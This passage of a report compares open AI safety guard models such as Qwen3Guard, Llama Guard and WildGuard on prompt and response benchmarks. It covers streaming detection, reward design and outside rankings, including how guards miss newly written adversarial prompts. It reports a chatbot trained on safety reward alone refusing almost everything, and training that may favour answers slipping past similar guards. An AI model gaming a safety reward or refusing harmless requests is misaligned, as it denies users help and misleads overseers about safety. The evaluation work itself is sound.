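| NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 |

On prompts, the choice of mode accounts for nearly 4 points of Qwen3Guard's score, enough to change the ranking. With either mode fixed, it scores slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual guard from another group, and about level with WildGuard. The other guards were scored without this choice, and adjusting their thresholds for each test set might have raised their scores too.

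Deployers can choose a mode, so the 90.0 is still a useful estimate of how well the guard can perform for someone who already knows which mode fits their policy. Finding out which mode fits takes a labelled sample of their own traffic.

The lead is firmer on responses, where either mode beats WildGuard by at least 2.5 points and both Llama Guards by more than 11. The 0.6-billion-parameter model also does well for its size. It averages about 85 on prompts in either mode, 5 points above Llama Guard 3, which is 13 times as large.

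One of the response sets covers the newer problem of harmful detail in the long working notes that reasoning models write before they answer. These notes can be harmful even when the answer isn't. The Qwen team ran BeaverTails prompts through several reasoning models and had people label the results. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 84.0 in strict mode, PolyGuard-Qwen 81.1, Llama Guard 3 72.0 and Llama Guard 4 59.3. The team had trained Qwen3Guard on this kind of text, including notes from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's own reasoning models.

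### 119 languages

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but its training data covers them unevenly. Chinese and English make up almost half of the data, and a machine translation model produced examples in 15 other languages. For the remaining languages, the guard relies mostly on the multilingual ability of the underlying Qwen3 model.

The team tested prompts in 40 languages with RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. The 8B model averaged an F1 of 85.0, compared with 80.9 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 46.6 for Llama Guard 3. That result depends heavily on strict mode. Across the 30 less prominent languages, the F1 was 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode, a much larger gap than in English (92.1 and 74.8). An operator who picks loose mode after testing it only in English could get a much weaker guard in other languages.

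On a test of responses in 17 languages, the 8B model averaged 77.6, compared with 74.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 65.8 for Llama Guard 3. The choice of mode made little difference.

### Politically sensitive topics

Most of Qwen3Guard's categories resemble those of other guards: violence, other illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, copyright and, for prompts only, jailbreaks. It also has a "Politically Sensitive Topics" category, which Qwen defines as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or harm society.

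Alibaba's team built a Chinese set of 1,412 prompts and 4,038 responses to test Qwen3Guard. In strict mode, the 8B model scored 88.6 on the prompts and 90.4 on the responses. PolyGuard-Qwen scored 48.3 and 46.5, Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8 and 28.0, and WildGuard scored 17.8 and 17.7. Since 862 of the prompts are labeled harmful, a guard that flagged every prompt would score 76. WildGuard, at 17.8, caught at most about one in six of the harmful prompts.

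The other guards scored low on the political set because they had not been trained on Alibaba's rule about political content, not because they are bad at Chinese. Llama Guard similarly had no category for some of the harms in NVIDIA's Aegis data. The guards did better on Chinese translations of WildGuard's test prompts, where WildGuard scored 82.0 and Llama Guard 3 scored 70.3. The political set also inflates Qwen3Guard's lead in Chinese. Qwen3Guard averages 85.1 on Chinese prompts, against 68.4 for PolyGuard-Qwen, but without the political set the gap shrinks from about 17 points to 5.

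The definition covers only falsehoods, but the guard cannot look up facts, and someone had to decide which claims about history or the government were false. Chinese law bears on that decision for a Chinese company. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, says China's rules for generative AI forbid content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. The article also reports that the company Interpretic AI tested a Qwen chat model, Qwen3.8-27B, on politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and another language model judged 98 of its 113 answers to be censored. Interpretic publishes a version of the model with the censorship removed, and nobody had replicated its test by November 1, 2026.

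That test did not include Qwen3Guard, which could flag a narrower range of political content. But a news site or a history teacher should test the guard on their own material before relying on it. The guard labels each flag with a category, so an operator can ignore flags that are only political. Changing what counts as political is harder, since the Qwen team says the model has no mechanism for adapting to local laws or a customer's policy.

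### Judging an answer as it appears

A language model converts each token, together with everything before it, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. Qwen3Guard-Stream passes the hidden state to small added classifiers, called heads. For the level of risk, the calculation is:

risk probabilities = softmax(W₂ · LayerNorm(W₁ · h))

Here h is the hidden state, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the result into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". A second head predicts the harm category. One pair of these heads classifies the prompt once, at its last token, and a separate pair classifies the answer again at every token.

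Training them requires knowing where each answer turns harmful, and people often disagree about the exact word. The team located it automatically:

1. Cut a harmful answer off after a given token.
2. Have several language models continue it many times.
3. Classify each completed answer with Qwen3Guard-Gen. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the token is a candidate.
4. Show the cut-off text alone to a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and ask whether it is already unsafe.
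5. Take the first token that passes both tests, and give it and every later token the answer's original label.

Step 4 prevents the guard from flagging harmless words as unsafe. If a user asks for bomb instructions and the answer begins "Here are the steps", most continuations will be dangerous, but the answer doesn't contain any instructions yet.

Stream flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so one such token alone doesn't interrupt the chatbot. To test the timing, annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 answers. The first token that Stream flagged fell inside that sentence in 86.0% of them. The team had dropped answers on which the annotators disagreed, so these were the clearer cases.

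Detection was slower on 569 outputs that included a model's reasoning. Stream detected the harm within 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, in 66.8% of them. In the rest, a user watching the reasoning live could read more than that before Stream flagged the harm, if it flagged it at all.

Judging partial text makes Stream somewhat less accurate than Gen. The 8B Stream model averages 81.1 on English responses, against 83.9 for Gen, again with the better mode on each set. But Stream needs much less computation to monitor a live answer, because Gen has to reread the answer from the start at every check. If Gen checks a 320-token answer every 32 tokens, it processes 1,760 tokens in total, while Stream processes 320.

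Stream works most easily with chatbots that share Qwen3's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. For other chatbots, Qwen advises converting the text into Qwen3's tokens and feeding them to the guard as they arrive. This is awkward because the two tokenizers may split a word differently, so the guard may have to wait for the rest of it. Some software runs Stream only after the answer is finished. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard stream* describes a function that runs Stream over a finished answer token by token and returns the worst verdict.

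### Using the guard to train a chatbot

A guard can also help train a model that then runs without it. The Qwen team did this with its small chat model Qwen3-4B, using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The prompts were plain and disguised harmful requests from AI2's WildJailbreak.

The team tried two rewards. The first gave 1 point if Qwen3Guard judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A model can maximise this by refusing everything. The second, a mixed reward, used another model's rating of how helpful the answer was, but capped it at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe answer. A refusal rated 3 would therefore get −5, while a safe answer with the same rating would keep its 3. This favoured safe, useful answers over refusals, and refusals over unsafe answers.

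The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. To avoid grading the model with the guard that had trained it, the team used WildGuard and, as a second judge, Qwen3-235B. These results are for the mode without written reasoning:

| Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
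| Rewarded for safety alone | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Mixed reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Rewarding safety alone produced a model that refused almost everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, as it appears to, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless ones. The mixed reward made the model much safer and less likely to refuse than before. In one example, a user asks how to make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The original model describes a rigged staircase, while the trained one gives advice on motive, suspense and consequences.

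WildGuard classified 1.9% of the answers as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. Part of the gap may be because a model that engages with dangerous requests produces more borderline answers than one that refuses them. Training against one guard may also favour answers that get past similar guards, including WildGuard. The 86.5% safety rate based on Qwen3-235B's classifications is the more cautious estimate.

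The training also lowered the model's scores when it wrote out its reasoning first. Its score fell from 55.9 to 51.2 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and from 65.6 to 63.5 on the AIME mathematics competition. Without reasoning, both scores fell by about a point.

The team also ran Stream alongside Qwen3-4B without the mixed-reward training. When Stream detected harm, the system went back, added an instruction to reconsider and tried again, up to five times. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-235B classified 85.7% of the answers as safe, almost the same as after the training. With reasoning, the figure was only 72.0%, compared with 83.4% for the trained model. Users also had to wait for an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it.

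### Since Qwen3Guard

As of early December 2026, the Qwen team does not appear to have released a successor to Qwen3Guard. The latest activity on Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face concerns its Qwen4 models. Alibaba launched the largest of these, Qwen4-Max, on November 16. Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* describes filtered training data and further safety training as safeguards, but does not mention a new guard model.

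TechNode's *Ant Group unveils AI safety models for agents and multimodal systems* (2026) reports that Ant Group, another Chinese company, released a guard for autonomous agents in July and described a second, SingGuard. According to inclusionAI's *SingGuard 8b*, a deployer can give SingGuard a written policy at run time, which Qwen3Guard was not designed to accept.

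## How outside tests rank the guards

Most of the scores so far come from the guards' own developers. Outside researchers' rankings disagree, partly because the guards do different jobs. This table covers the current versions, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Guard | Size | What it judges | Harm categories | Languages | Images | Customer's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | Prompts, responses | 14 | English; Meta tested seven others | Yes | By editing the category list |
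| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4B | Prompts, responses | 23 | 12 | One per request | Yes |
| WildGuard | 7B | Prompts, responses, refusals | Names none | English | No | No |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8B | Prompts, responses, use of documents, function calls | Built-in criteria, one at a time | English | No | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 4B or 8B | Prompts, responses, refusals | 9 | 119 | No | No |

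Nemotron 3.5 uses the same 23-category taxonomy as an older 8B guard, according to NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety*. The categories include "Needs Caution" and "Other". NVIDIA allows commercial use under the OpenMDW licence, but deployers must also accept Google's terms for the underlying Gemma model. IBM Research offers the Granite Guardian collection under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

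### GuardBench

Bassani and Sanchez (2024), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 13 models on 40 datasets in *GuardBench*. They chose 35 English datasets from more than 100 candidates and added five of their own. Four of the new datasets are translations of about 31,000 prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. The fifth has 22,000 safe and unsafe answers that an uncensored model wrote to harmful requests. Bassani and Sanchez left out jailbreaks and any dataset with labels from an automated tool.

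These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | English prompts | German prompts | Answers to harmful requests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.6 | 71.8 | 66.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| Aegis Defensive | 85.0 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| Aegis Permissive | 84.1 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| MD-Judge | 86.1 | 68.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Mistral 7B, its developer's policy | 80.4 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 82.6 |
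| Mistral 7B, MD-Judge's policy | 85.6 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 87.8 |

Both Aegis models beat Llama Guard on prompts, by a wider margin in German than in English. The Defensive model had the lowest score in this table on XSTest. That set has many harmless questions that sound alarming, so the model probably flags too much. It also scored below Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation data, 66 to 74, much as it had in NVIDIA's own test.

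Mistral 7B is a chat model that was not trained as a guard. When Bassani and Sanchez replaced its instructions with MD-Judge's policy, its score on English prompts rose by 5 points, above both Llama Guards and both Aegis models. Changing the wording of the policy therefore helped more than NVIDIA's extra training of Llama Guard, which had added about 3 points.

The paper did not cover WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 or Granite Guardian, and Qwen3Guard did not exist yet. A public leaderboard followed in 2025. IBM Research reported that Granite Guardian models held six of its top ten places. IBM's best four models scored 85 or 86, and the guards from NVIDIA and Meta scored 82, 80, 78 and 76.

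IBM's six places on the leaderboard are less impressive than they sound, because all six models are versions of Granite Guardian. NVIDIA's two entries were still the original Aegis models. The leaderboard's average also depends far more on prompts than on responses, because five of its six scores come from the same prompts in five languages. Still, IBM's guards did well in the four languages other than English, even though IBM had trained them only on English data.

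### Public prompts and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy was much lower on the new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
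|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 60.7% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Accuracy can mislead here because the two groups contain different mixes of prompts. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that labelled everything safe would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The two columns of estimates remove this effect. They follow from Young's totals, on the assumption that each guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on the other harmless ones. (Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts,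 but the published scores fit the stated total of 1,445.)

Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, even though it caught roughly the same small share of harmful prompts in both groups. The share Qwen3Guard caught did fall, from about nine in ten to three in ten.

Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points of accuracy, the smallest drop, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either group and correctly labeled just 66% of the harmless ones safe. In 11% of cases it wrote an ordinary chatbot reply instead of a verdict, sometimes including the harmful content it should have blocked. Nemotron did the same in 14% of cases.

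Young suspects that the developers trained their guards on public test prompts, but acknowledges the experiment can't prove it. The new prompts may simply be harder, because their author wrote them to get past guards and some read like questions an honest person might ask. There are also so few new prompts that the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

Llama Guard may also have done poorly on the public prompts because about 700 of the 800 harmful ones are jailbreaks, and its categories cover only the underlying harms. Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreaks, and Granite Guardian can check for them.

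### Ranking guards by recall

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali ran 14 guards on 79,331 English samples for *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a paper posted in May 2026. They ranked the guards by recall, arguing that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. The false positive rates below follow from the recall and precision they reported.

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
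| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 84.0% | 46% | 75.6 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 77.3% | 31% | 76.1 |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33% | 73.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 68.8% | 25% | 72.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose mode | 46.8% | 7% | 61.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 11% | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 7% | 38.0 |

Qwen3Guard had the highest recall but wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe items, and Nemotron had a slightly better F1. Among these guards, the larger models missed the most unsafe items, with Llama Guard 4 missing 67% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missing 75%.

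About 85% of the samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets that an automated service called Perspective scored for toxicity. Bassani and Sanchez had excluded the collection from GuardBench because of those automatic labels. Harsh and colleagues labeled a snippet unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. All the safe items come from this collection, and 79% of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so most were borderline. The guards would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary messages.

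Llama Guard caught 81% of the violent items but only 19% of the harassment and 12% of the profanity. Harsh and colleagues suspect that it matches keywords instead of understanding the text. A simpler explanation is that its taxonomy has no category for harassment or profanity. The missing categories can't fully explain the results, though, since Qwen3Guard in loose mode caught more harm than Llama Guard with fewer false alarms.

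Ranking guards by recall alone ignores false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a guard with 84% recall and a 5% false positive rate raises 84 true alarms and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so only about one alarm in seven is right. At the 46% false positive rate from the test, it would raise about 4,550 false alarms. This problem is less visible in the test because more than half of the items are unsafe, which keeps Qwen3Guard's precision at 69%.

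Going by the two Qwen3Guard rows, strict mode would catch 37 more harmful messages than loose mode in the same 10,000, but raise about 3,870 more false alarms, or roughly 100 for each extra catch. Strict mode is therefore worth using only if missing a harmful message is worse than raising about 100 false alarms. That may be true for a message about suicide, especially if a false alarm only adds an unnecessary helpline number, but it is unlikely to be true for swearing. Real traffic has fewer borderline messages, so there would probably be fewer false alarms per extra catch.

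### Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers newer versions, including Nemotron 3.5 and Granite Guardian 4.1. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which had several guards in the test, but says it conducted the analysis independently. However, NVIDIA had already published Nemotron 3.5's scores on two of the three datasets, XSTest and AI2's test set (the third was ToxicChat).

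The 7,232 prompts include 5,083 from ToxicChat, but the headline F1 weights the three datasets equally. Artificial Analysis did not score responses, so the results don't measure how well a guard catches harmful ones.

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard ran with their built-in instructions. Granite Guardian needs a criterion to judge by, so Artificial Analysis wrote one that allows educational, fictional and news content. Granite Guardian's score therefore depends partly on how well that criterion matches the datasets' labels. The Mistral results in GuardBench suggest that different wording could change the score by several points.

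The comparison also measured each guard's delay on 450 prompts, sent one at a time. The guards ran on similar NVIDIA hardware, except for OpenAI's moderation service, which ran over the internet, so its times aren't directly comparable. An application can often check a prompt while the chatbot starts work, but it may have to hold back an answer until the guard has checked it. The test didn't measure delay when thousands of users send messages at once.

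Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best. It recommends guards with few false alarms for consumer chat and creative tools, and guards with high recall for medical tools and child safety.

### Disagreement over the same answers

Guards can disagree sharply even about identical text. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) gave three Arabic chat models 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Three guards then judged the answers. Qwen3Guard in strict mode marked 19.8% of the answers from one chat model, Karnak 1, as unsafe, compared with 8.8% for Llama Guard 4 and 0.8% for PolyGuard. PolyGuard rated Karnak the safest of the three chat models, while the other two guards rated it the least safe.

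Two people labelled each of 1,440 answers to see which guard was right, and a third settled disagreements. They found 610 unsafe. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Guard | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 84.7% | 89.0% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 4% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 3% |
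| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3% |
| Labelling everything safe | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |

The majority vote did much worse than Qwen3Guard alone, because two guards that rarely flagged anything could outvote it. Qwen3Guard was weaker at detecting refusals, where its labels matched the human ones 72.6% of the time.

Abdelnasser and colleagues chose the answers so that at least one guard had flagged roughly half of them. Harmful answers that all three guards missed are probably underrepresented, which inflates the measured recall. This especially favors Qwen3Guard, which raised the most flags. PolyGuard's result is surprisingly poor, since it was less than 4 points behind Qwen3Guard in Alibaba's test of responses in 17 languages. The poor result may come from the kind of answers in the Arabic test or from a problem with how PolyGuard was run.

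### Why the rankings conflict

The tests define harm differently, as the Qwen team found with the public benchmarks it used. Scores also depend on the subject of the messages. Researchers tested 19 guards on *PolyGuard*, a dataset that has the same name as the guard and covers eight fields, including law, finance and computer code. Many of the guards scored very differently from one type of risk to another.

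Changing the threshold for what counts as harmful can change a guard's ranking. Qwen3Guard 4B would have fallen from first to tenth on recall if Harsh and colleagues had counted "controversial" as safe. In Young's test, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had higher accuracy than the 8B version, 59.9% to 48.4%. The 1B model caught 58% of the harmful prompts, against 22% for the 8B model, but was right on only 64% of the harmless ones, against 97%. Which model is better depends on the share of messages that are harmful.

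The tests also cover different versions of the same guard. The GuardBench paper covers Llama Guard 1 and 2, Young's test covers version 3, and the May 2026 test covers version 4. IBM's leaderboard result is for Granite Guardian 3.0 to 3.2, but the current version is 4.1.

Even the same version of a guard can get very different results in different tests. Young tested WildGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3, and so did Harsh and colleagues. In Young's test, WildGuard caught 78% of harmful prompts and Nemotron caught 45%. In the other test, Nemotron was slightly ahead, 77% to 74%. Some of this difference probably comes from how the testers ran the guards. When Young tried seven instruction formats, between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs were not readable verdicts. A deployer who used the wrong format could see the same problem.

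Overlap between training and test data can also favour some guards. The two GuardBench models that had trained on ToxicChat's training portion both scored about 82 on that dataset, while the best of the others scored 68. WildGuard has a similar advantage on AI2's test set, which Artificial Analysis used. To measure how much this overlap inflates a score, researchers would need new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty, and Young's prompts do not.
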